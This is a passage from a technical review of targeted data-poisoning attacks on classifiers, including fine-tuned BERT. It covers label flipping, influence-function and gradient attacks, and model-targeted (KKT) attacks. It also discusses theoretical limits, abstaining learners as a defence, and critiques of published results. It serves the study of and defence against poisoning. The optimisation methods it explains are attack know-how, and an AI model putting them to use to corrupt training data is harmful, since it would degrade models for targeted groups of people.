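An overparameterised linear model has more adjustable numbers than training examples. Feldman proves that such a model treats a group almost uniformly if examples from different groups point in nearly perpendicular directions and the model separates the classes by a wide enough margin. The proof covers groups with a single training example, so it doesn't directly apply to a group with dozens of conflicting labels. It also needs very many dimensions. In Feldman's illustration, on the order of n² dimensions are enough for n training examples. With 25,000 examples, n² is about 600 million, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Fewer dimensions might also be enough, but Feldman doesn't prove this.

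For most neural networks, locality is a conjecture. Feldman considers it likely because a network's last hidden layer has some of the properties of nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak have a proof for certain shallow, wide networks, if developers stop training early and the labels aren't too noisy. This proof is least likely to help at a poisoning rate just above 1, where the theorem predicts a switch, because almost half of the group's labels then contradict the other half. The effects in experiments are also less extreme than the theorem predicts. In Jagielski and colleagues' main tests, no group fell to 0% accuracy even at α = 2.

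### A possible limit for every learner

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit that doesn't depend on locality. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs at least m clean examples to classify a particular test input correctly. The conjecture is that if the training set has n examples, any defence can tolerate at most n/m poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

In the group model, this agrees with the theorem. A learner needs about 1/w examples to get one, on average, from a group of weight w. Setting m = 1/w gives a tolerance of about wn points, which is the group's expected size. With n = 1,000 and w = 0.01, that is ten points.

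The conjecture has been proved in two special cases. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) cautions that adding up its limits over many test inputs can overstate an attacker's power, since different inputs may need different poisoned points. This problem does not arise in the group model, where the same points affect every member. Members of a real group may be less alike, so an attacker might need more poisoned points to affect them all.

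### Ways around the theorem

A learner can avoid the theorem's limit by using information from other groups. If a group's neighbours all have label 0, a model with a simple boundary may ignore a few dozen points labelled 1 in the middle. But a group whose correct label is 1 can look exactly like a poisoned group, so the model will get some unusual groups wrong. The learner still faces the two-worlds problem, with the neighbours' labels as extra evidence for one of the worlds.

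Large models may already share information in this way. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization helps models combine rare examples and features. A prediction that combines several rare examples would not depend only on one group's labels.

The theorem also assumes that nobody knows the group weights. A developer who knows that a group should make up 1% of the data would notice if it made up 2%. The change would reveal the attack, but not which labels are false. Knowing the weights wouldn't help against an attacker who relabels existing points, because the group's size stays the same.

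A developer with trusted labels can tell world A from world B. If every member of a group has the same true label, one reliable example from that group is enough. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only algorithmic defences with no human input, and suggest using a diverse and carefully annotated validation set. With this approach, the developer would have to know which groups might be attacked.

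### Learners that can refuse to answer

The remaining option is to abstain. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) introduced a learner that gives each label with a robustness level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data and the true rule is among those the learner considers. Earlier work often guaranteed only that an attacker could not have changed the prediction. A classifier that always answers "negative" meets that standard, however many mistakes it makes.

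To classify an input x, the learner finds the rule with the fewest training errors among all rules that give x label 0. It then does the same for label 1 and answers with the label whose best rule makes fewer errors, abstaining if the two tie. If the rejected label is the true one, the attacker must have corrupted at least as many training points as that label's best rule gets wrong.

Suppose a group has ten training examples, all with label 0, and the other groups have no conflicting labels. Label 1 could be right only if all ten were corrupt, so the learner answers 0 and guarantees this against up to nine corrupted points. If an attacker adds ten examples with label 1 to the group, the labels tie and the learner abstains. If the attacker adds eleven, the learner wrongly answers 1, but it guarantees that answer against only ten corrupted points, so the error doesn't break the guarantee.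 A user who wants protection against eleven would treat the answer as an abstention.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner with this kind of guarantee can be certain to cover more inputs. They take two rules that disagree on a small part of the training data, and label half of the disputed points according to each. An attacker could have produced this dataset whichever rule is true, so the learner can't safely answer on an input where the two rules disagree. If the attacker can change a fraction η of the data, the only inputs the learner can be guaranteed in advance to answer are those where all rules within a distance of 2η from the truth agree.

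For a learner that can choose each group's label separately, this means a group must make up more than 2η of the data. In a Zipf distribution with 50,000 groups and η = 1%, only the four most common groups are large enough, and they contain about 18% of inputs. The learner could not guarantee in advance that it would answer on the other 82%.

Coverage is much better if the labels have a simple structure. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, a straight boundary separates two classes, and inputs are spread evenly through a nine-dimensional ball. Given a large enough training set, their learner can guarantee correct answers on more than 80% of inputs with 1% of the data poisoned. A straight boundary links the label in each region to the labels elsewhere, so an attacker can't change one region without contradicting a lot of clean data. Rare groups whose labels are unrelated to their neighbours'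 lack this protection.

Older theory is less useful for protecting a chosen group. As Balcan and colleagues point out, the malicious-noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, is about an attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate. A learner with a guaranteed overall error of at most 1% could still misclassify every member of a group that makes up 1% of inputs.

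## Label-flipping experiments on tables, images and text

Jagielski and colleagues tested label flipping on neural networks trained on tables, images and text. In the most affected groups, error rates usually rose by tens of percentage points, while the average rise elsewhere was at most about 3 points. Even in the most affected groups, the models were far from failing on every input. The published figures cover only these groups, so they overstate the effect on a typical group.

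### Datasets and models

The experiments used the UCI Adult, CIFAR-10, UTKFace and IMDB datasets. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. Jagielski and colleagues removed children under 15 from UTKFace to improve the model's performance, which left 20,054 faces.

The UCI Adult model is a network with one hidden layer of ten units, and the smaller CIFAR-10 model is a simple image network. Both are trained from scratch. The other models start from networks already trained on a large general dataset, VGG-16 for images and the language model BERT for text. The small versions update only the end of the network, about 8,000 parameters in VGG-16. The large versions fine-tune the whole network, about 134 million parameters in VGG-16 and 110 million in BERT.

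Jagielski and colleagues attacked groups at poisoning rates (α) of 0.5, 1 and 2. They averaged the target damage over the one, five and ten groups where it was highest. Because BERT is slow to train, they attacked only a sample of the 100 IMDB clusters.

### Damage in the worst groups

The table gives the results for cluster matching. The number of poisoned points at α = 1 equals the average size of the five worst groups in the training data.

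| Dataset and model | Poisoned points at α = 1 | Worst five, α = 0.5 | Worst five, α = 1 | Worst five, α = 2 | Worst one, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 45 | 19.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 121 | 16.3% | 32.7% | 48.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned VGG-16 | 181 | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| UTKFace, last layer of VGG-16 | 48 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 33.5% | 55.6% |
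| UTKFace, fine-tuned VGG-16 | 38 | 24.4% | 38.5% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| IMDB, end of BERT | 171 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 6.1% | 20.3% |
| IMDB, fine-tuned BERT | 136 | 3.5% | 12.9% | 30.3% | 50.6% |

These attacks need little poisoned data. At α = 1, the poisoned points increase the size of the CIFAR-10, UTKFace and IMDB training sets by between 0.5% and 1.4%.

Jagielski and colleagues seem to misstate the number of poisoned points in one UCI Adult result. They write that the worst cluster reached 66.7% damage at α = 2 with 48 poisoned points, but 48 is the cluster's average size, so an attack at α = 2 should need about 97. Their UTKFace counts are correct, with 38 points at α = 1 and 19 at α = 0.5.

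The attack did more damage to the fine-tuned models than to the small ones in almost every comparison, a pattern that Gupta and colleagues later studied directly. The film reviews were the hardest to attack. With the small version of BERT, the five worst clusters lost only 6.1 percentage points of accuracy even at α = 2.

Adding more poison didn't always increase the damage. On UCI Adult, the average damage over the ten worst clusters fell from 24.0% at α = 1 to 22.4% at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictability of neural network training, and note that damage always rose with α for models whose loss has a single minimum. Noise from small test groups could also explain the drop.

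### Picking the worst groups inflates the damage

Jagielski and colleagues picked the worst groups using the same test results they report, so the figures favour groups that did badly partly by chance.

If an attack raised the error rate by 10 percentage points in each of 100 clusters, and each cluster had 60 test images, the measured rises would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The measured rise would average about 18 points in the five worst clusters and be about 20 points in the single worst, even though the attack damaged every cluster equally.

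Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, describe the same problem in fairness research. They show that measures based on the best and worst of many groups exaggerate the differences between them, especially when some groups are small. Small groups are common in these datasets; in UCI Adult, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people.

Chance can't explain the largest results. The five worst clusters for the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model had about 70 test images each, if they were as common in the test data as in the training data. With groups that small, picking the five worst could inflate the average damage by roughly 12 points, which would still leave about 50% at α = 1. The fine-tuned UTKFace model had only about 33 test faces per cluster, so this selection could account for roughly 17 of its 38.5 points. The 9.4% for the smaller UTKFace model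 at α = 0.5 could be largely noise.

The results for the single worst groups are even less reliable. For the smaller UTKFace model, they are 0.222, 0.222 and 0.556 at the three poisoning rates. The paper doesn't give the number of test faces, but these decimals match 2/9 and 5/9, so the test group could be as small as nine faces. They also match 8/36 and 20/36, and about 35 test faces would be normal given the group's average training size of 40.3. One changed prediction would shift the damage by 11 points with nine faces and by 3 points with 36.

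The average size of 40.3 also suggests that the worst group changed. Jagielski and colleagues averaged sizes over the three poisoning rates, so a single group would have given a whole number. The rise from 22.2% to 55.6% therefore probably compares different clusters and doesn't show how one cluster responds to more poison.

The worst clusters in both image datasets were smaller than average. In CIFAR-10, the average cluster had 250 training images, while the averages for the five worst ranged from 121 to 181. In UTKFace, the average cluster had 70, while the averages for the five worst ranged from 38 to 48. Small clusters might be more vulnerable, but their measurements are also noisier, so they are more likely to rank among the worst by chance. Choosing the worst clusters on half of the test data and measuring the damage on the other half would have removed this bias.

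The paper gives no average over all groups, but the published figures limit what it could be. At α = 1, they imply that the clusters ranked sixth to tenth by damage lost an average of 42 percentage points of accuracy for the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model, 27 for the fine-tuned UTKFace model and 14 for UCI Adult. Lower-ranked clusters lost no more than the tenth, so a typical UCI Adult cluster lost at most about 14 points, and possibly much less.

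### Collateral damage

At α = 1, attacks on the five worst clusters caused the following average collateral damage:

| Dataset | Small model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| UCI Adult | 1.4% | Not tested |
| UTKFace | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| IMDB | −0.29% | 0.53% |

Even at α = 2, the highest collateral damage on IMDB was 0.16% for the small model and 0.99% for the fine-tuned one.

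These figures are low compared with the target damage, but they apply to far more people or images. For example, if 10,000 new faces had the same mix of groups as the UTKFace training data, about 54 would belong to a typical attacked cluster. For the fine-tuned model, target damage of 38.5% would mean about 21 extra mistakes among those 54 faces, while collateral damage of 2.9% would mean about 288 extra mistakes among the rest.

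Before the attack, this model classified 96.3% of test faces correctly, so its error rate outside the group would rise from about 3.7% to 6.6%. A developer who had previously trained a clean version would probably notice such a change. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives about 45 extra mistakes inside the group and 129 outside. Members of the group face a much higher risk of error, but most of the extra mistakes affect other inputs.

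### Feature matching and demographic groups

Jagielski and colleagues compared feature matching with cluster matching on UCI Adult and on UTKFace with the smaller model. These are the averages for the five worst groups:

| Dataset | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Features | 14.3% | 21.0% | 19.5% |
| UCI Adult | Clusters | 19.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
| UTKFace | Features | 9.4% | 14.0% | 19.2% |
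| UTKFace | Clusters | 9.4% | 13.2% | 33.5% |

Attacks on clusters did more damage than attacks on annotated groups at every poisoning rate on UCI Adult, but only at α = 2 on UTKFace. The comparison also favours clusters, because it uses the five worst-hit of 100 clusters but the five worst-hit of at most 20 annotated groups in UTKFace. Even if both kinds of group were equally vulnerable, the five worst results would be more extreme in the larger pool.

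Feature matching may have a further disadvantage on UTKFace, where the model classifies faces as male or female. Most groups defined by race and age contain both men and women. If the attack adds photographs from such a group and labels them all "male", about half of the labels would be correct and those photographs harmless. The model would probably misclassify only the women. Clusters from the network's last layer probably avoid much of this problem, since the model is trained to separate men from women in that layer.

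On UCI Adult, an attack using feature matching at α = 2 lowered the model's accuracy by 14.7 points for Black women who had finished high school. On UTKFace, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for one group of Latino and Middle Eastern people, defined partly by age. Jagielski and colleagues present these examples as evidence that an attacker could make a model less fair.

The UTKFace example is probably weaker evidence, although it looks more dramatic. The worst group's damage was exactly 40% at all three poisoning rates, which is what two mistakes on five test photographs would give. This group also accounts for most of the average damage at α = 0.5, where the five worst groups averaged 9.4%, so the other four must have averaged less than 2%. The 15.2-point loss for White people aged 30 to 45 is likely to be more reliable because that group is presumably much larger, although attacking a large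 group also takes far more poison.

### Clusters from a different architecture

The attack on VGG-16 that used clusters from ResNet-50 was weaker, but it still caused target damage of about 15–16% and collateral damage of at most 2%. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps the attacker but isn't necessary.

However, the results are strangely uniform. Average damage to the worst one, five and ten clusters was between 15.5% and 16.6% at all three poisoning rates, so the worst cluster was hardly worse than the average of the worst ten. When the clusters came from VGG-16 itself, average damage to the worst ten rose from 20.6% at α = 0.5 to 51.1% at α = 2, and the worst cluster at α = 0.5 had about twice the ten-cluster average.

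One explanation is that each ResNet-50 cluster only partly matches a region in VGG-16's representation, and the matching part already fails at α = 0.5. Some of the 15–16% may also not come from the poison. Two networks trained on the same clean data make somewhat different mistakes, and this alone would raise errors in the worst of 100 clusters. Training a second clean VGG-16 and ranking the clusters in the same way would measure this effect, but the paper doesn't report this test. The 15–16% is therefore weaker evidence that the attack works across architectures than it appears to be.

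### Comparison with the theorem

When all members of a group have the same true label, the theorem about locally dependent learners predicts no damage below α = 1 and total damage above it. The measured damage increased more gradually. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model lost 29.4 points on its five worst clusters at α = 0.5 and 62.7 points at α = 2. IMDB comes closest to the predicted threshold, but damage to the fine-tuned model was 3.5% at α = 0.5 and 30.3% at α = 2, still much less than total failure.

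Mixed labels could explain part of the difference. When a group's labels are mixed, its prediction switches at a lower poisoning rate, and the switch does less damage. Average damage across many mixed groups could therefore appear at α = 0.5 and still be below 100% at α = 2. The paper doesn't report how mixed the clusters' labels were, so the averages alone can't rule this out.

UTKFace provides clearer evidence against strict locality, at least for annotated groups. A learner that gave everyone of the same race and age the same label would misclassify nearly all the men or nearly all the women in each mixed group. The smaller UTKFace model correctly classified the gender of 84.6% of test faces, so it must use differences between people within these groups. The theorem assumes that such differences don't help predict the label.

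A network can still be local in its own representation of the data. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* by changing 20% of the labels in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. When the wrong labels were spread randomly, the network still classified almost 100% of test digits correctly, but when they were all in a few dense patches, accuracy fell to about 80%, with the errors concentrated in those patches.

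Drory and colleagues also found that the probabilities a network assigns to each class were close to the proportions of the labels on nearby training examples, so the network usually predicted the most common label among them. This explains why random errors, which rarely form a local majority, do little harm. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) more recently tested simpler classifiers and found that flipping 20% of the MNIST labels lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected model by only 7 percentage points.

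The dense patches are an easier target than the groups in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments because they no longer contain correct labels. Label flipping by adding points leaves every correct label in place, so the same region contains both right and wrong labels. Some small areas within a cluster will have more poisoned points than clean ones even at α = 0.5, and others will have fewer even at α = 2. If a network responds to these small areas, the damage would increase gradually as α rises.

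A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only one neighbour is the extreme case. In a group whose true labels are all the same, its expected damage at the three poisoning rates is 33%, 50% and 67%. The figures for the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model are fairly close, at 29%, 62% and 63%, but they cover only the five most damaged of 100 clusters. The nearest-neighbour classifier would have the same expected damage in every cluster with uniform labels, so most of the CIFAR-10 model's clusters must have been more resistant.

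These networks therefore seem to be partly local. Labels on similar examples strongly influence a prediction, which is why a small amount of concentrated poison can work. The networks may seem only partly local because examples from outside the cluster also influence the prediction, or because the regions that the network treats alike don't match the attacker's clusters. The results for clusters from ResNet-50 fit the second explanation, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

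### Later experiments

In the closest independent test, Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 attacks on annotated groups in UCI Adult, CivilComments (internet comments that the model checks for toxicity) and CelebA (celebrity photographs from which the model predicts gender). They reported results for individual groups and averages across groups, so their evidence doesn't depend on picking the worst few groups.

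Their results confirm that label flipping can do serious damage. At α = 2, target damage to one CivilComments group with 5,541 members averaged 79% across the models. But the attack hardly worked on the smallest annotated groups, where the average damage was 4% in CivilComments and 9% in CelebA. Gupta and colleagues relabelled existing points instead of adding new ones and didn't use clusters, so this is not an exact replication. Their experiments show that some groups can barely change even when average damage to the worst-hit groups is high. Rose and colleagues also found large differences between UCI Adult groups, using stronger attacks than label flipping.

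The models in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and there appears to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work uses different attacks. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) made newer image models misclassify 95–100% of a chosen cluster, but their attacker controls the training software and can change labels during training, which gives them much more power than someone who can only contribute data.

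*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested ordinary label flipping against a whole class. Changing 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, made a model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by up to 2.9 points. The lack of a drop suggests that the clean model was already bad at recognising trucks or that the poisoned model improved on other vehicles. A developer can check accuracy on an entire class more easily than on an unlabelled group within one.

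## Poisoned points computed by optimisation

Label flipping copies ordinary members of the group and changes only their labels. An attacker who can also change the inputs can calculate which changes would do the most damage. Some attacks estimate how a small change to a poisoned point would affect the model's loss on the group. Others start with a faulty model the attacker wants and search for points that would make training produce it. On simple models, these attacks usually do more damage than label flipping, but they are slower or require more knowledge, and there is little evidence that they work on large neural networks.

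### How one training point affects a prediction

Influence functions estimate a poisoned point's effect on the model without retraining. To measure the effect directly, the attacker would have to add the point and retrain after every small adjustment to it. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

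The estimate relies on gradients. The gradient g(z) of the loss on an example z is a list with one number per model parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The calculation goes as follows:

1. After training on n examples, the model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero.
2. A new example z adds g(z)/n to the average gradient, so the minimum moves.
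3. The distance it moves depends on how sharply the training loss curves upwards. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, records this curvature for every pair of parameters. The parameters change by about −H⁻¹g(z)/n.
4. Multiplying this change by the gradient on a test example gives the change in the test example's loss.

$$\text{change in loss on } z_{\text{test}} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, g(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} g(z)$$

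A positive result means that the new example makes the model worse on the test example.

The Hessian captures how firmly the clean data fix each parameter, which can vary widely. If the curvature is 100 along one parameter and 1 along another, the same gradient moves the second parameter 100 times as far. Poisoned points therefore have the most influence in directions where the clean data hardly vary. They also have more influence when the model fits them badly, because their gradients are then large, so mislabelled examples are a good starting point for the attack.

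The Hessian also takes the most computation. A model with p parameters has p² second derivatives, and calculating and inverting the full table takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training points. For the fine-tuned VGG-16, with 134 million parameters, the table would have about 18 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹g by repeatedly calculating the product of H and a list of numbers, without writing out the table. Each product takes about as long to calculate as a gradient. This makes the method possible on larger models, but it is still slow.

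### From one prediction to a whole group

Koh and Liang turn the estimate into an attack by calculating how it changes with each pixel of a training image. They move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the test loss, retrain the model, and repeat.

One experiment used a model that distinguished dogs from fish, in which training adjusted only the last layer. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Each of those 591 images was then attacked separately. Changing one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to notice, reversed the prediction for 57% of them. Changing ten training images per attack reversed all but one of the 591 predictions.

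Attacking a group only requires adding up the effects on its members. If a₁, a₂ and so on are correctly labelled members from the auxiliary data, the attacker tries to make this sum as large as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_j g(a_j)\Big)^\top H^{-1} g(z)$$

The attacker can add up the members' gradients first, so each step needs only one slow calculation with the Hessian, however large the group is.

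Koh and Liang did a small version of this with 30 photographs of Koh's dog. Changing one training image made the model misclassify 16 of them. They calculated the changes using the same 30 photographs, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would work on new ones. Jagielski and colleagues instead calculate the poison from the auxiliary data and measure damage on unseen members of the group. They also drop the requirement that the changes be invisible and only require valid pixel values, so a person checking the images might notice the changes.

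### Removing the Hessian

Jagielski and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, which they call gradient optimisation. It assumes that the victim's training consists of a single step from an unpoisoned model. With n clean examples zᵢ, m poisoned points qⱼ and a step size η, the parameters θ change as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} = -\frac{\eta}{n+m}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(z_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} g(q_j)\Big)$$

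Let G be the gradient of the loss on the group with its correct labels. For a small step, the loss on the group changes by about G multiplied by the change in parameters. The attacker can't affect the clean examples' part of this. The poisoned points contribute

$$-\frac{\eta}{n+m}\; G^\top \sum_{j=1}^{m} g(q_j),$$

which is largest when their gradients point in the opposite direction to G. Training lowers the loss on the poisoned points by moving against their gradients, so it then moves along G and raises the loss on the group.

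The published derivation has a confusing sign. Jagielski and colleagues maximise the product of the two gradients, which would make the poisoned points' gradients point the same way as the group's. This works only if the group's gradient is calculated with the attacker's wrong labels. With the correct labels, the formula would produce points that help the model classify the group. When there are two classes, an example's gradients under the right and wrong labels point in exactly opposite directions, so maximising the product with the wrong labels has the same aim as minimising it with the correct ones.

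Apart from scale, the result is the influence formula with H replaced by the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as equal in every direction. The attack can therefore favour changes that training on the clean data will largely undo. Suppose the group's loss rises three times as steeply along one parameter as along another, but the training loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first. Gradient optimisation concentrates on the first parameter, even though the second is about 33 times as useful after allowing for curvature.

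### Results on face images

Jagielski and colleagues compared the methods on ten groups of faces from UTKFace. Both optimised attacks start from label-flipped points. The table gives the average target damage.

| Model and attack | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of VGG-16, label flipping | 3.2% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Last layer of VGG-16, gradient optimisation | 4.9% | 15.5% | 20.6% |
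| Last layer of VGG-16, influence | 23.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuned VGG-16, label flipping | 13.4% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned VGG-16, gradient optimisation | 13.1% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

On the last-layer model, the influence attack at α = 0.5 did almost twice as much damage as label flipping at α = 2, with a quarter of the poison. All three attacks used the same groups, so a lucky choice of groups is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the comparison covers only target damage, and the attack would be easier to notice if optimised points also cause more errors outside the group.

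The influence attack took an average of 5.4 hours and gradient optimisation about 40 seconds. Part of this difference is because Jagielski and colleagues ran the influence attack for 250 steps and gradient optimisation for 50, but each influence step was also about 100 times slower. The extra steps might also explain some of the greater damage the influence attack did.

On the fine-tuned model, gradient optimisation took about 55 seconds and made the attack less effective than plain label flipping. The influence attack did not finish one step in five minutes, so 250 steps would take more than 20 hours.

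### Why the estimates may fail in large networks

Influence functions suit the last-layer model well because training only fits a linear classifier to fixed features. The loss is therefore convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Fine-tuning also changes the features, and the final model depends on its starting point and the order of the training data.

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates could still work under these conditions. In a convolutional network that hadn't finished training, the estimated and actual effects of removing single training points had a correlation of 0.86. But this network had only 2,616 parameters, while the fine-tuned VGG-16 had about 51,000 times as many. Jagielski and colleagues attribute their poor result to the fragility of influence functions in deep networks, which Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021.

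Influence functions also assume a tiny change to the training data, but an attacker poisoning a group adds dozens of similar points at once. Koh and Liang described the effect of a whole subpopulation on a model as an open question. Basu, You and Feizi point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) that removing a group of training points can move the best parameters so far that the usual estimate becomes inaccurate. Adding second-order terms improved their estimates for linear models, so the problem isn't confined to deep networks.

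Label flipping doesn't depend on any such estimate. Its inputs are real members of the group, so they are likely to stay close to other members even if the network's features change during training. This may be why it remained more effective on the fine-tuned model.

### Choosing victims that resemble each other

Gradients also help explain why some sets of inputs are easier to attack together. If the gradients of 30 images point the same way, one change to the model raises the loss on all of them. If the gradients are equally long but perpendicular to each other, a change of the same size can raise the loss on each image by only about 18% as much (1/√30).

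Jagielski and colleagues tested this by using influence functions to attack sets of 30 dog photographs, with a single poisoned training image for each set. They chose ten sets at random and ten from clusters. In the five most vulnerable sets of each kind, the attack succeeded on an average of 24% of the images in the random sets and 60% in the clustered ones. The best attack of each kind made the model misclassify all 30 images. Without those two sets, the averages for the remaining four were 5% for random sets and 50% for clustered ones.

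Successful attacks also took fewer steps on clusters (250) than on random sets (380). This is weak evidence, because the averages imply that only one random set was completely misclassified.

The Witches' Brew attack makes small changes to training images so that their gradients match the gradient that would train the model to misclassify its victims. It also works better on clustered victims. With 500 poisoned images per attack, its ten best attempts succeeded on an average of 11.4% of random victims and 26.4% of clustered ones, although one very vulnerable cluster accounts for part of the gap. These experiments measure success on the inputs the attacker chose in advance, so they don't show how many other members of the cluster the model would misclassify.

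### Steering training towards a target model

Influence and gradient attacks start from the clean model and look for changes that increase the damage. An attacker can also work backwards from a target model, a set of parameters that already fails on the group. This avoids the major difficulty of having to retrain to find out what model a set of poisoned points will produce. The attacker already knows the desired model and only has to find points that lead to it.

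Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used this idea to raise a model's overall error rate while evading filters that delete unusual training points. They call the target model "decoy parameters" and look for parameters with high test error but low training error. Their method is the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of an optimisation problem. If training ends at the target model, the gradients there must cancel. Ignoring regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, the condition is

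$$\sum_{z \in D} g(z) + \sum_{z \in D_p} g(z) = 0,$$

with every gradient calculated at the target model. The attacker knows the first sum and looks for poisoned points that cancel it. For linear classifiers with two classes, copies of just two different points are enough in theory, one from each class.

The KKT attack needs to know the number of poisoned points in advance. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proposed a method that adds them one at a time:

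1. Train a model on the clean data and any poisoned points found so far.
2. Search all possible inputs and labels for the point where the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add this point to the poisoned data.
4. Repeat until the largest remaining difference is below a chosen limit ε, or the attacker has done enough damage or run out of points.

Each new point fits the target model much better than the current one, so training on it moves the current model towards the target. Suya and colleagues prove that this works for convex losses with suitable regularisation. If θ_p is the target model and θ_c the clean model, then after T poisoned points the largest difference in loss is at most

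$$\varepsilon = \frac{r(T) + L(\theta_p; D) - L(\theta_c; D)}{\gamma T}.$$

L(θ; D) is the total loss of model θ on the clean data, and γ is constant for a given task and target. The term r(T), from the theory of learning from a stream of examples, grows roughly as log T, so ε shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds points.

### How many points a target model needs

Suya and colleagues also calculate how many points any attack would need to reach a given target model. The reasoning compares the target with some other model θ that fits the clean data better. Training will choose the target only if the poisoned points make up for its extra loss on the clean data. One point can contribute at most the largest possible difference in loss between the two models. Without regularisation, the number of poisoned points must therefore be at least

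$$\frac{L(\theta_p; D) - L(\theta; D)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x,y) - \ell(\theta_p; x,y)\,]},$$

where ℓ is the loss on one point. If the target's total loss on the clean data is 500 higher and no point can favour it by more than 2.5, the attacker needs at least 200 points. Any θ gives a valid bound, so Suya and colleagues try all the models that their loop passes through and keep the highest result.

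They tested both attacks on the UCI Adult income task, using 15,682 training examples and two linear classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. They took clusters of low earners that the clean model classified perfectly and chose target models that misclassified every member of the cluster. The last two columns give accuracy on the cluster after each attack.

| Classifier and group | Poisoned points | Lower bound | KKT attack | Suya and colleagues' attack |
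|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, group 1 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| SVM, group 2 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| SVM, group 3 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| Logistic regression, group 1 | 2,005 | – | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Logistic regression, group 2 | 1,630 | – | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| Logistic regression, group 3 | 2,428 | – | 60.2% | 0.6% |

Any attack that produced the same SVM models would have needed at least about 86–89% as many poisoned points as this one used. This lower bound isn't available for logistic regression because the search in step 2 finds only an approximate maximum.

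The KKT attack was weaker, and its results were erratic. On the first SVM group, it reduced accuracy to 1.1% with 80% of the points, slightly below the 2.7% that Suya and colleagues' attack achieved, but only to 15.4% with all the points.

All of these attacks used a lot of poison, between 10% and 15% of the training set. With 20 clusters, an average group would have about 392 low earners, so α would be between about 4 and 6. The attacker also knows the exact training data and can add any valid input with any label. Jagielski and colleagues' label-flipping attacker has neither advantage.

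Even so, label flipping came fairly close. In another test, Suya and colleagues stopped their attack when accuracy on the group reached 0%, which took 1,179 to 1,649 poisoned points. The same number of label-flipped points reduced accuracy from 100% to between 2.8% and 31.4%. They suggest that wrong labels already work well on a compact group, and that this dataset leaves little room for optimisation because 53 of its 57 features can only be 0 or 1.

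The method has worked less well on neural networks, where the proof doesn't apply. Suya and colleagues tried it on a small network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with all the 1s as the group. Accuracy on the group fell by less than 2 percentage points, even with about half as many poisoned points as clean ones. The attack beat label flipping only after they restricted the search to real, wrongly labelled images from the dataset, which made it a way of choosing images for label flipping. The results also varied widely with the network's random starting parameters, and the attack remained unstable on convolutional networks.

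### Choosing the target model

Many models fail on the same group, and some are much easier than others to reach by poisoning. Both of Suya and colleagues' formulas include the target model's extra loss on the clean data, so a good target fails on the group but otherwise fits the clean data well.

In an example from Rose and colleagues, using an artificial two-dimensional dataset, the attack needed 87 points to make an SVM misclassify half of a group. With another target model that had a higher loss on the clean data, it needed 647 points for the same group. The attack does not take the attacker's real goal into account, so it uses points to reproduce every feature of the target model, including mistakes unrelated to the group.

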